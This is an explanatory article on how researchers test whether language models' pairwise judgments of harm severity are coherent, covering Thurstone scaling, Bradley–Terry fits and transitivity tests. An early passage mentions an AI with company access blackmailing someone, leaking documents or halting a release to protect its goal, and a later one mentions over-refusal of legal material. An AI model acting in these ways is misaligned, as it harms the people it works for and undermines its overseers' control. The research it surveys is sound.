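# Measuring the coherence of harm-severity judgments in language models

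## What severity judgments are and how pairwise comparisons scale them

A severity judgment is a language model's answer when asked which of two harms is worse, or how bad a single harm is. Researchers collect hundreds of these judgments and check whether they are coherent, meaning that a single ranking of the harms accounts for all of them and that they stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as which harm the question mentions first. Researchers usually use pairwise comparisons, which are questions that show two options and force a choice between them. They then use the choices to fit a severity scale, which gives each harm a number. Psychologists developed this method of measuring opinion about a century ago, and one of its first uses was to measure how serious people thought various crimes were.

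An AI system with access to a company's computers might threaten to reveal someone's private affair unless that person complies with a demand, send confidential internal documents to an outsider, or use a restricted control to halt an approved software release for a day. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, included all three in a list of 22 harms that they put to a language model. In an invented example, a model judges the threat worse than the leak, the leak worse than the stoppage, and the stoppage worse than the threat. These answers form a cycle, and no ranking fits them, because whichever harm is ranked worst, the model has judged another one worse. Three pairs with two possible answers each allow eight sets of answers. Six match the six ways of ranking three harms, and the other two are cycles.

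A model's judgments are coherent when they are consistent with one another, whether or not they are right. For example, a model could judge any loss of money worse than any number of deaths, bigger losses worse than smaller ones, and more deaths worse than fewer. These judgments fit a single ranking, and the model could repeat them however the question was phrased, but the ranking would still be monstrous. When judgments are incoherent because they form a cycle, at least one must be wrong if the harms have a true order, but the cycle doesn't show which.

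### Worse, more wrong, less preferred, refused

The question of which harm is worse closely resembles other questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An act can be gravely wrong but do no damage, like a failed poisoning, or do great harm with little wrongdoing, like a tired nurse's fatal slip. In *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, Warr (1989) surveyed Dallas residents and found, in 336 usable replies, that people treat wrongfulness and harmfulness as separate dimensions. Their view of a crime's seriousness followed whichever they thought was greater, though a substantial minority saw no difference in moral gravity between the crimes and went by harm alone. *Public Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime* (2020), which reports a Belgian survey of 1,278 people, describes the public's reasoning as more moralist than consequentialist. The wording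 of the question also affects judgments. *Moral judgment reloaded* recounts an experiment in which people judged transgressions more severely when the question contained "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contained "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

The word "worse" is ambiguous whether or not a language model is judging. Jaipersaud and Creager asked about every pair of harms in five wordings, including which action would be worse to perform and which would be more harmful to perform, and averaged the answers. The ambiguity seems to have mattered little for their list, since leaving out any one wording barely changed the ranking (the rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or above, where 1 means an identical order). But dropping one of five wordings is a weak test, and a list chosen so that the most wrong actions are not the most harmful might give a different result.

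Preference depends partly on what the chooser stands to gain or lose. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students dilemmas in which sacrificing a few people would benefit more people, and asked whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. On average, the students called the sacrifice acceptable with a probability of 0.43 and said they would make it with a probability of 0.51, so some chose acts they had judged unacceptable. When the victim was a close relative, students were readier to approve of the sacrifice than to make it. Jaipersaud and Creager use separate prompts for judgment and preference. One set asks which of two harmful actions is worse, and the other asks which outcome the model would prefer when it can save a goal only by committing a harm.

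Refusal is a decision about whether to help, so a model may refuse two requests even if it judges one far more harmful. For example, it may decline to forge either a meeting notice or an order sending people into an unsafe building, while judging the forged order far worse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) located and deleted the pattern of internal activity that drives refusal in one open model, OLMo-3. The refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while the model's score on moral judgment hardly moved (0.73 against 0.75). In the Llama family, however, refusal drew on moral content more broadly. Severity and caution can also go together in practice. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a panel of three models ranked legal extracts by the severity of their content, under a rubric which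 stated that the ranking did not predict refusal. The prompts that triggered over-alignment, meaning excessive caution with legitimate legal material, still clustered among the hundred or so most severe extracts.

### How a language model gives an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

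A choice probability is how likely the model is to pick one option of a pair. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If they have access to the model's token probabilities, they can instead end the prompt just before the answer letter and read the probabilities of the two letters. Suppose the first option's letter has a probability of 0.60 and the second's has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two, 0.80, gives a choice probability of 75% for the first option.

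Jaipersaud and Creager read the letters in this way from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their 22 harms make 231 pairs. They presented each pair in the five wordings and in both orders, ended every prompt with "Final answer:", and averaged the choice probability over the ten versions. This method takes little compute, and nobody has to interpret a reply. It also excludes some replies that a person might think reasonable, such as that the two harms are equally bad or can't be compared. Sampled answers can include those replies, but they introduce sampling error. If the true probability is 88%, an estimate from fifty answers will typically be off by four or five percentage points.

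Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers use example conversations and feedback on the model's replies to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, the representation of moral content forms during pretraining and the refusal mechanism forms mostly during post-training. Whoever deploys the model can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the conversation. These instructions may assign a persona, which is a character for the model to play, such as a loan shark. Without an assigned persona, the model answers as its default persona, the assistant that post-training produced. The system prompt for the 231 pairs told the model only that it was comparing harmful actions and should return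 a label, so the resulting scale belongs to the default persona and might differ under another.

### Thurstone's nineteen offences

Louis Thurstone taught psychology at the University of Chicago, where the standard exercise in measurement was to have students decide which of two weights felt heavier. He recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he found it more interesting to ask them which of two offences was more serious. He wanted a theory that would let him calculate missing percentages in his table of results from the others.

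Thurstone's 1927 study, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, covered 19 offences, from vagrancy, smuggling and bootlegging to kidnapping, rape and homicide. He paired each offence with every other, which made 171 pairs, and 266 students underlined the more serious offence in each pair. The students had a sheet of definitions and had to choose one even if they were guessing. Thurstone was measuring how serious people judged the offences to be. He granted that the group's judgments might be quite wrong by some objective standard, but he did not address that question.

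His way of turning votes into distances starts from common sense. If 90% of people call A worse than B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between B and C. To say how much larger, one needs a theory of why the votes split. Thurstone supposed that an offence does not strike a person as equally serious every time. The impression fluctuates around an average, and the fluctuations follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Faced with a pair, the person compares two momentary impressions and underlines whichever is greater. The chance that offence 1 comes out as worse than offence 2 is then

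P(1 over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where μ is the average seriousness of an offence and σ the spread of the impressions it makes. The function Φ turns a distance, in standard deviations, into a share of the bell curve: Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

To calculate the scale values, Thurstone treated all the spreads as equal, a simplification psychologists now call Case V. He then estimated a separate spread for each offence and checked the formula against the votes. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had a scale value of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. Dividing the difference in scale values, 0.711, by the combined spread, 0.753, gives 0.94, which corresponds to a prediction that 83% of students would call seduction the worse offence. In the actual votes, 82% did. For many pairs the prediction was even closer, and the largest errors Thurstone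 mentions were 8 or 9 percentage points.

Thurstone saw a weak point in his argument. It begins with a single person who judges the same pair again and again, but his data came from 266 students who each judged it once, and one person's wavering is different from disagreement among many people. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later conceded that the bell curve is almost certainly wrong for a group on some topics, such as a taste for artichokes or oysters, where opinion may be lopsided or split into two camps. A language model is arguably closer to Thurstone's imagined subject than his students were, because it can judge one pair any number of times with no memory of its last answer. But some of the variation in its answers comes only from the random sampling of tokens, and it is unclear whether anything inside the model resembles a fluctuating impression.

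Vagrancy ranked lowest on the scale and rape highest, with all four sex offences above all the property offences. But when the students compared rape and homicide directly, 56% called homicide worse. Rape ranked higher on the scale because of how the students judged each of the two against the other 17 offences. With 266 students voting, 56% is about two standard errors from an even split, so the reversal may be noise, as Thurstone suggested. It is still an early case of a fitted scale contradicting a direct comparison.

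Student opinion had also produced an actual circle by then. For *Moral Valuations About Men and Women*, Brogan had students at the University of Texas in 1922–23 rank sixteen bad practices for men, rank them again for women, and say whether each practice was worse in one sex than in the other. The 99 women judged men's gambling worse than men's lying, men's lying level with women's lying, women's lying worse than women's gambling, and women's gambling worse than men's gambling. Brogan thought this an absurd contradiction, but it may be less serious than it looks. The averages were close together, and "level" covered anything from 34 to 66 on a hundred-point index, which leaves room for real differences. A group's combined judgments can also form a circle even when each member's ranking is consistent.

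Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated Thurstone's exercise with American students. Homicide had replaced rape as the offence judged most serious, and the other sex offences were judged less serious than before, relative to crimes against persons and property. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same 171 pairs to 260 college students in the late 1990s and found that the resulting scale values had a correlation of 0.51 with those from 1927. Stone considered this surprisingly stable. That seems generous, because a correlation of 0.51 means that the old scale accounts for only roughly a quarter of the variation in the new one.

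*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) examines eighty students' comparisons of ten crimes. Their pooled answers fitted Thurstone's model very well, but when Borg analysed the students individually, about 69% of the averaged data proved to mix distinct subgroups. Members of these subgroups divided the crimes into sets and regarded crimes from different sets as incomparable in seriousness. The scale therefore described the population, and few of the students may have had anything like it in mind.

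### From percentages to a severity scale

Much of the work on language models uses a slightly different formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It replaces the bell curve with the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and easier algebra:

P(1 over 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Here s is a harm's position on the severity scale, and P depends only on the difference between two harms' positions. Solving the formula for this difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

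The choice between the two formulas rarely makes a practical difference. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) reports that their estimates are nearly identical, and *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) explains that acoustics researchers can use either to scale loudness and distortion from listeners' comparisons. Both formulas belong to a wider family of models that use a fixed curve to convert the difference between two numbers into a probability. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether any model in this family describes a given set of comparisons. The 2025 utility engineering study fitted scales from the same family to the preferences of language models.

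For example, suppose a model judges harm A worse than harm B 88% of the time, and B worse than C 73% of the time. The odds for A over B are 88 to 12, or 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. For B over C, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the logarithm is about 1. If C is placed at 0, B is at 1 and A is at 3. The fit therefore predicts how the model will compare A with C, even though that pair was not used in the calculation. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, so the model should judge A worse than C 95% of the time. Thurstone's curve, given the same two percentages, predicts 96%.

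Suppose the observed figure for A over C is only 60%. The majority answers still rank A over B over C, so the judgments are transitive, but no three points on a line reproduce those percentages. With equally many answers for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts A 0.92 above B and B 0.26 above C. It predicts 71.5% for A over B, 56.5% for B over C and 76.5% for A over C, where the language model gave 88%, 73% and 60%. The fit orders all three pairs correctly but misses each percentage by 16.5 points.

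In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, the fitted order matched the direction of Qwen's choice on 98% of the 231 harm pairs. The four or five exceptions were all pairs on which the choice was close to even. When the researchers held comparisons back from the fit, the scale predicted the direction of 96% of them. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's judgments of these harms fit one ranking, but much weaker evidence about the gaps between the harms. Both figures count only directions, and even the misfitting example above would score 100% by that measure.

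### What a fitted scale can hide

The fitting procedure will usually return a scale even when the judgments are not consistent with one. If a language model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each 70% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts all three harms at the same point and predicts 50% for every pair. A model that chooses at random ends up with the same scale. Distinguishing the two requires examining the choice probabilities themselves, as statistical tests of transitivity do.

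Averaging over the two orders of presentation has a similar effect. If a model always picks whichever harm comes first, the average is 50% on every pair, as though it found all the harms equally bad. For the legal extracts, the panel abstained whenever the two orders disagreed. This keeps the habit out of the scale, but the scale alone doesn't show how common the habit was. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which uses language models to compare texts on qualities such as the negativity of an advertisement, states the usual assumption that all comparisons are independent. Ten rewordings of one question to one model are hardly independent, and error margins calculated as if they were will probably be too narrow.

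The method also requires some variation in the answers. If every answer goes the same way, the odds are infinite and the gap between the harms has no definite size. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) recommends the technique only where the differences are small enough for observers to disagree. Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compare ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession, and found so many unanimous or nearly unanimous pairs that he had to replace the ordinary procedure with a version for incomplete data. The same problem is likely to arise when a language model compares harms ranging from a ten-minute delay to a hundred deaths. Token probabilities avoid it in a sense, since they can distinguish 99.9% from 99.99% where fifty sampled answers would probably be unanimous either way, but it is far from obvious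 that such a difference reflects severity.

The size of the gap between two harms measures how reliably the model picks one as worse, not how much worse it is in the usual sense. A model might judge an eleven-minute delay worse than a ten-minute delay 99% of the time because the comparison is easy, which would put the two delays 4.6 units apart. Two very different atrocities might have nearly the same position because the model picks each about half the time. The scale also has no natural zero. Adding the same number to every position leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Jaipersaud and Creager set the average to zero by convention. A harm with a negative value is less severe than the average of that list, but may still be terrible.

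Models probably have a counterpart to Borg's subgroups. A model might always judge the blackmail threat worse than the leaked documents under one persona, and always judge the reverse under another. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two personas would then give both harms the same severity, one that neither persona assigns them.

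## Transitivity: whether the judgments fit any ranking

A fitting procedure returns a severity scale whether or not the judgments follow one, so researchers have to check for a ranking directly. They do this by testing transitivity, which means that a language model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should also judge A worse than C. If the model gave the same answer every time, they would only need to look for cycles. But a model may judge A worse than B only 70% of the time, and it isn't obvious how to apply transitivity to percentages.

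### Why noisy choices are hard to test

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the problem with a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, so the student begins to doubt her rationality. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days they meet and always picks the closer place, so her choices fit a sensible ranking each day and form a cycle only when the student combines the days.

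Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices fit a ranking, but he can't always be picking the closer place, even if he teaches somewhere different each day. Whenever the coffee shop is closer than the alumni centre, either the library is closer than the alumni centre or the coffee shop is closer than the library. If he chose by distance, each of those would happen 10% of the time, so he would pick the coffee shop over the alumni centre at most 20% of the time, not the 30% we see.

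A language model could resemble either adviser. If it judges severity by physical injury in some answers and by betrayal of trust in others, its combined answers may form a cycle, even though each standard alone gives a consistent ranking. Condorcet described the same effect in elections in 1785.

The best-known evidence that people have intransitive preferences comes from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He had people choose between five gambles, showing them each of the ten pairs 20 times, and found cycles in some people's majority choices. A ranking that changes from day to day could explain those cycles, and so could sampling error if the choices were close to even. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with the correct statistical distribution, only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues later checked 107 sets of choices, pooled across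 participants, for patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce. They found 12, of which four were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance in 107 tests.

### Three tests for choice probabilities

Psychologists have restated transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities, and three versions appear repeatedly in research on moral judgment. They call each version a model because it describes how a chooser with transitive rankings could still give varying answers.

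The weak utility model allows for one ranking plus errors. Choice probabilities pass if there is a ranking such that

P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 whenever A ranks above B.

One can check the weak utility model on each triple of harms. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) must also be at least 1/2. The high certainty model replaces 1/2 with 9/10, so the chooser may depart from the ranking at most one time in ten on any pair. Judgments that satisfy the high certainty model also satisfy the weak utility model.

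The general random utility model allows for many rankings. Every time the chooser faces a question, each harm gets a severity U at random, and the chooser picks the harm with the higher one:

P(A over B) = Pr(U_A > U_B)

The severities may rise and fall together, so that all the harms to property seem worse on some occasions than on others. Since each draw puts all the harms in order, the chooser is in effect drawing a transitive ranking from a lottery, much as the day of the week picked the adviser's ranking. The reasoning that ruled out the other adviser now gives a limit for any three harms, the triangle inequality:

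P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

With up to five harms, choice probabilities pass if every triple satisfies this inequality in every order. With more harms, further inequalities apply, and it is easier to have a computer search for weights on the possible rankings that reproduce the probabilities.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on language models. They used the triples (1, 1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) to show that the weak utility and general random utility models are independent. The table adds four more triples.

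| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility | High certainty | General random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | pass | pass | pass |

The triple (1, 1, 0.5) passes the weak utility model because an even split between A and C is compatible with the ranking ABC. But no lottery over rankings can produce it. If the chooser always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking in the lottery must put A above C, so the chooser could never be at 50% on that pair. The inequality gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. With (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), the majority choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them, but a lottery does if the chooser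 uses ABC 40% of the time and BCA, CAB and CBA 20% of the time each.

A chooser who tosses a coin for every pair passes the tests of both the weak utility model and the general random utility model, as the row of 0.5s shows. Any triple whose probabilities all lie between one third and two thirds satisfies the triangle inequality. Passing is therefore weak evidence of an underlying ranking when the choices are close to even.

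Judgments that exactly follow a Bradley–Terry scale pass both of these tests. They also meet a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity: when A ranks above B and B above C, P(A over C) must be at least as large as the greater of P(A over B) and P(B over C). They meet it because the distance from A to C on the scale is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C.

### Counting cycles

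Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a simpler measure in 1940. It uses one answer per pair and counts circular triads, which are sets of three items whose answers form a cycle. Longer cycles don't have to be counted separately, because if a complete set of answers contains any cycle, it also contains a cycle of three.

In a triad with no cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. One can therefore count the orderly triads from each item's number of wins, s, and subtract them from the total. For n items, the number of circular triads is

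T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

The largest possible value of T, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

The manual page *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* includes an example from the 1940 paper in which a dog chooses between six foods. Meat and chocolate each won four comparisons, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. Five of the 20 triads were circular, out of a possible maximum of eight, so the coefficient was 0.375. Random choices among six foods also produce five circular triads on average. The chance level of the coefficient is also 0.375 for seven items, but it falls to 0.125 for 22 items and approaches zero for long lists, so coefficients from lists of different lengths aren't directly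 comparable. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) provides a way to calculate a confidence interval for the coefficient.

The count of circular triads can be misleading as a measure of how far someone is from having a ranking. Suppose a person ranks 102 harms and answers every pair accordingly except one. If that pair is two places apart in the ranking, there is one circular triad. If it consists of the worst harm and the mildest, there are 100. Regenwetter and colleagues use an example like this to argue against counting cycles at all. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raise a similar objection to that paper's numerical index of intransitivity, which is not based on a model of choice. The count also treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. Still, a slip on the most lopsided pair is arguably more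 troubling than a slip between neighbours, and the coefficient is easy to compute.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) computed this coefficient for three small open models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models chose which of two homeless households or two emergency patients should have priority. The paper compared the coefficient with how well each model's final rankings agreed from one run to the next. Llama had the highest coefficient on all four data sets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable on all four, but its coefficient was the lowest on three. A model can therefore have few cycles within a run and still produce a different ranking next time, or have many cycles and still produce a similar one.

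They also report that the share of circular triads stayed about constant as the lists grew. On an evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scale it would fall towards zero, because most triads in a long list contain items that are far apart. This comparison is weak because they sampled the shorter lists at random from the full list, which makes the expected share the same at every length. They also randomised which case came first in each question, so a model with a strong tendency to pick the first option would produce cycles even if its priorities were consistent.

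### People's moral choices

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) applied the three tests to the moral choices of 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with the weak utility model and the general random utility model. The version that kept errors below a low limit performed poorly. The general random utility model performed best in a Bayesian comparison, which suggests that people have transitive moral rankings but waver between them.

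With 28 people, the study can't rule out a minority whose judgments are intransitive. If one person in ten had such judgments, a sample of 28 would include none of them about 5% of the time. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) also tested people's moral judgments against transitivity and other axioms of rational choice, using 21 versions of a war dilemma that asked how many civilians should be sacrificed.

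### Five language models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues adapted the human experiment for language models. They drew on moral foundations theory, which holds that people weigh several distinct kinds of moral concern, and used seven of its principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they took six one-sentence vignettes from a published collection. About 30 people had rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale. The researchers arranged the vignettes in six blocks, from most to least severe. The first block includes a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats, a man who blocks his wife from leaving home, and an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The last includes a teacher who hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

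Each block has seven vignettes, which make 21 pairs. The models had to choose the "morally worse" situation in each pair and reply with only its number. They were therefore judging wrongness rather than harm, and some of the acts, such as having sex with a frozen chicken, harm nobody in any obvious way. The researchers read the choice probabilities from the first token of the reply and asked every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model and 60 sets in all. They queried the models between January and April 2026.

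| Language model | Weak utility (of 12 sets) | High certainty (of 12) | General random utility (of 12) | Blocks with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

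A 60% pass rate on the weak utility model is far above chance. Seven items form 21 pairs, and each pair can go two ways, which makes 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible patterns of answers. Only 7!, or 5,040, of them match a ranking. Random answers would be transitive 0.24% of the time, so we would expect none of the 60 sets to pass by chance. Random answers are transitive more often when there are fewer items, 12% of the time with five and 75% with three, so high transitivity in a study with short lists can be weak evidence of coherence.

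Most of these judgments clearly have some structure, but that structure isn't always moral. When the researchers swapped the order of the two vignettes in every pair, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block (87%) produced a different ranking or different violations. The swap changed whether the set of judgments passed the weak utility model in eight combinations and the general random utility model in five.

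Grok's answers on the most severe block show that passing the tests can mean little. In the original order, Grok ranked the man confining his wife as the worst act and the ambassador's joke as the mildest. With the order swapped, it ranked the joke worst and the confinement mildest, and almost exactly reversed the rest of the ranking. This second set of answers passed all three tests. Grok was probably responding largely to position, and a preference for one position produces a perfectly transitive ranking if the vignettes always appear in a suitable arrangement.

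GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a different problem in the second block. In both orders, both models' judgments broke transitivity on the same three acts: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. This cycle may well be real, since it appeared in both orders and in models from two companies. But the published tables don't give the probabilities for these pairs, and if all three were near 50%, the cycle may reflect only near-ties. The second block was also the only one where DeepSeek had the same result in both orders.

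The rankings had some common features. In 28 of the 36 sets that passed the weak utility model, violations of physical care ranked first or second in severity. Violations of authority and loyalty took the two mildest places in 20 of the 36. Sanctity violations varied the most in rank and appeared at both ends.

All five models answered without reasoning first, because the researchers could not read token probabilities after a model had reasoned. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities. Models that reason before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, and it is an open question whether their judgments are more transitive.

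### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers usually average a model's answers over wordings, orders or items before looking at the ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, all five models except Llama 4 passed both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. The rankings of those four models were nearly the same, with physical care first and loyalty last, and they resembled those of most people in the human study. Gemini's average passed the general random utility model, although all 12 of its individual sets had failed it.

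They call this an aggregation artifact. The general random utility model is especially prone to it because the choice probabilities that pass form a convex region. The average of several sets that pass must also pass, but the average of sets that fail can easily pass too. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards 50%, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy. For example, if a model picks A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, the average is 55%.

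Averaging can also produce a cycle under the weak utility model. The triples (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0) each fit a ranking, but their average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), forms a cycle.

Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in their own results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears in both orders of the fourth block. "Illusory" also seems too strong for the averages. Four models from different companies are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so the averages probably capture a common tendency to judge physical cruelty worse than disloyalty. Part of that tendency may come from the vignettes, since the human raters had scored the physical-care violation as more wrong than the disloyal act in every block. The averages can't show that a model applies the ranking to individual cases.

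The averages mix two operations. Averaging over the two orders of a pair is a standard correction for position bias, but averaging over blocks combines different acts, such as a boy trapping cats and a teacher using a ruler. It would be useful to know how many of the 30 combinations pass after averaging over the orders alone. Jaipersaud and Creager averaged only over versions of the same pair, which is easier to defend. Still, they found a close fit for the averages, and the answers to individual prompts may fit a ranking less well.

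### Whether people and language models are comparable

All 28 people passed both the weak utility model and the general random utility model, while the language models passed the first on 60% of their sets and the second on 22%. Much of this gap may come from how the researchers ran the tests, so the results may not show that people's moral judgments are transitive and language models' often aren't.

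The researchers applied a statistical test to the human choices because a person's choice probabilities can only be estimated from repeated answers. Such a test rejects a model of choice only when the answers depart from it by more than chance would plausibly explain. For the language models, the researchers had exact probabilities and counted any departure as a failure. Suppose a language model judges A worse than B 88% of the time, B worse than C 73% of the time and A worse than C 60% of the time. Under the triangle inequality, the first two probabilities minus the third can total at most 1. Here the total is 1.01, so the language model fails by one percentage point. If a person with the same probabilities answered each question 20 times, the standard error of that total would be about 0.17, and it would take some 20,000 answers per question to detect the violation reliably.

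Very confident judgments can fail in the same way. With probabilities of 99.99%, 99.99% and 99.9%, a model departs from its ranking in at most one answer in a thousand but still violates the inequality. At least three of the eight sets that passed the high certainty model failed the general random utility model. The researchers had to allow some tolerance for rounding, but their preprint has a placeholder instead of the figure. The 22% is therefore hard to interpret. The 60% is more robust, although a set can also narrowly fail the weak utility model if three of its choices are nearly even.

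The level of averaging also differs. Wasson and colleagues cite the human study as an example of research that pools responses across items or conditions, so it may be fairer to compare it with the language models' averages. Four out of five of those passed the weak utility and general random utility models and none passed the high certainty model, which is very close to the human result.

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 much as psychologists test people. The models chose between gambles, including Tversky's, presented in six formats. The researchers collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, and ran statistical tests of the weak utility model and the general random utility model on each set of answers. They found substantial evidence of a violation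 in only 11 of 600 tests, and ten of those tests were of the general random utility model. All 11 involved versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct.

These older and weaker models look almost as transitive as people, which supports the suspicion that the method affects the results. But the gambles came in sets of five and differed only in the size and probability of the prize, so they were probably easier to rank than moral violations. A direct comparison would collect as many answers per question from each language model as from each person, pool them in the same way and apply the same statistical test. It would still not explain the reversals between orders, which are too large to be due to tolerance.

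### One ranking with errors or several rankings

A language model's answers may not fit one ranking because they come from several. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare 50 items from each of four lists. One list came from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one person or another, and the models were asked whom to sacrifice. The other lists covered jokes, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

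The researchers found violations of strong stochastic transitivity on nearly every list, and the violations were too large for any single scale with independent noise to explain. They remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers say that the violations rule out all random utility models, by which they mean models with independent noise. The general random utility model lets the severities vary together and doesn't imply strong stochastic transitivity.

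Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single scale, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the half-lives. On the Moral Machine, one scale was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's judgments, while the other models' judgments required the equivalent of two to five. They suggest that a language model contains something like a parliament of perspectives, learned from authors and annotators with different values.

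The factual lists complicate this interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its component rankings and 41st in the main one. A city has only one population, so these rankings reflect patchy knowledge. Patchy knowledge, for instance about how much damage a data leak does, could also produce multiple rankings of harms. The fit alone doesn't show whether the cause is patchy knowledge or a conflict of values.

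These results are compatible with the low pass rate of 22%, even though a mixture of Bradley–Terry scales is a special case of the general random utility model. The mixture only had to predict better than a single scale, whereas to pass, the judgments on a set of seven acts had to match some lottery over rankings almost exactly. Chawla and colleagues also pooled four wordings and two orders before fitting the mixture, which makes a match easier.

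Having several rankings isn't necessarily a defect. Wasson and colleagues point out that a language model with many kinds of users might reasonably draw on more than one moral outlook, in which case the general random utility model is the appropriate standard. The high certainty model would be more suitable for a system that must follow a fixed protocol in a high-stakes setting.

### Whether a cycle is always a mistake

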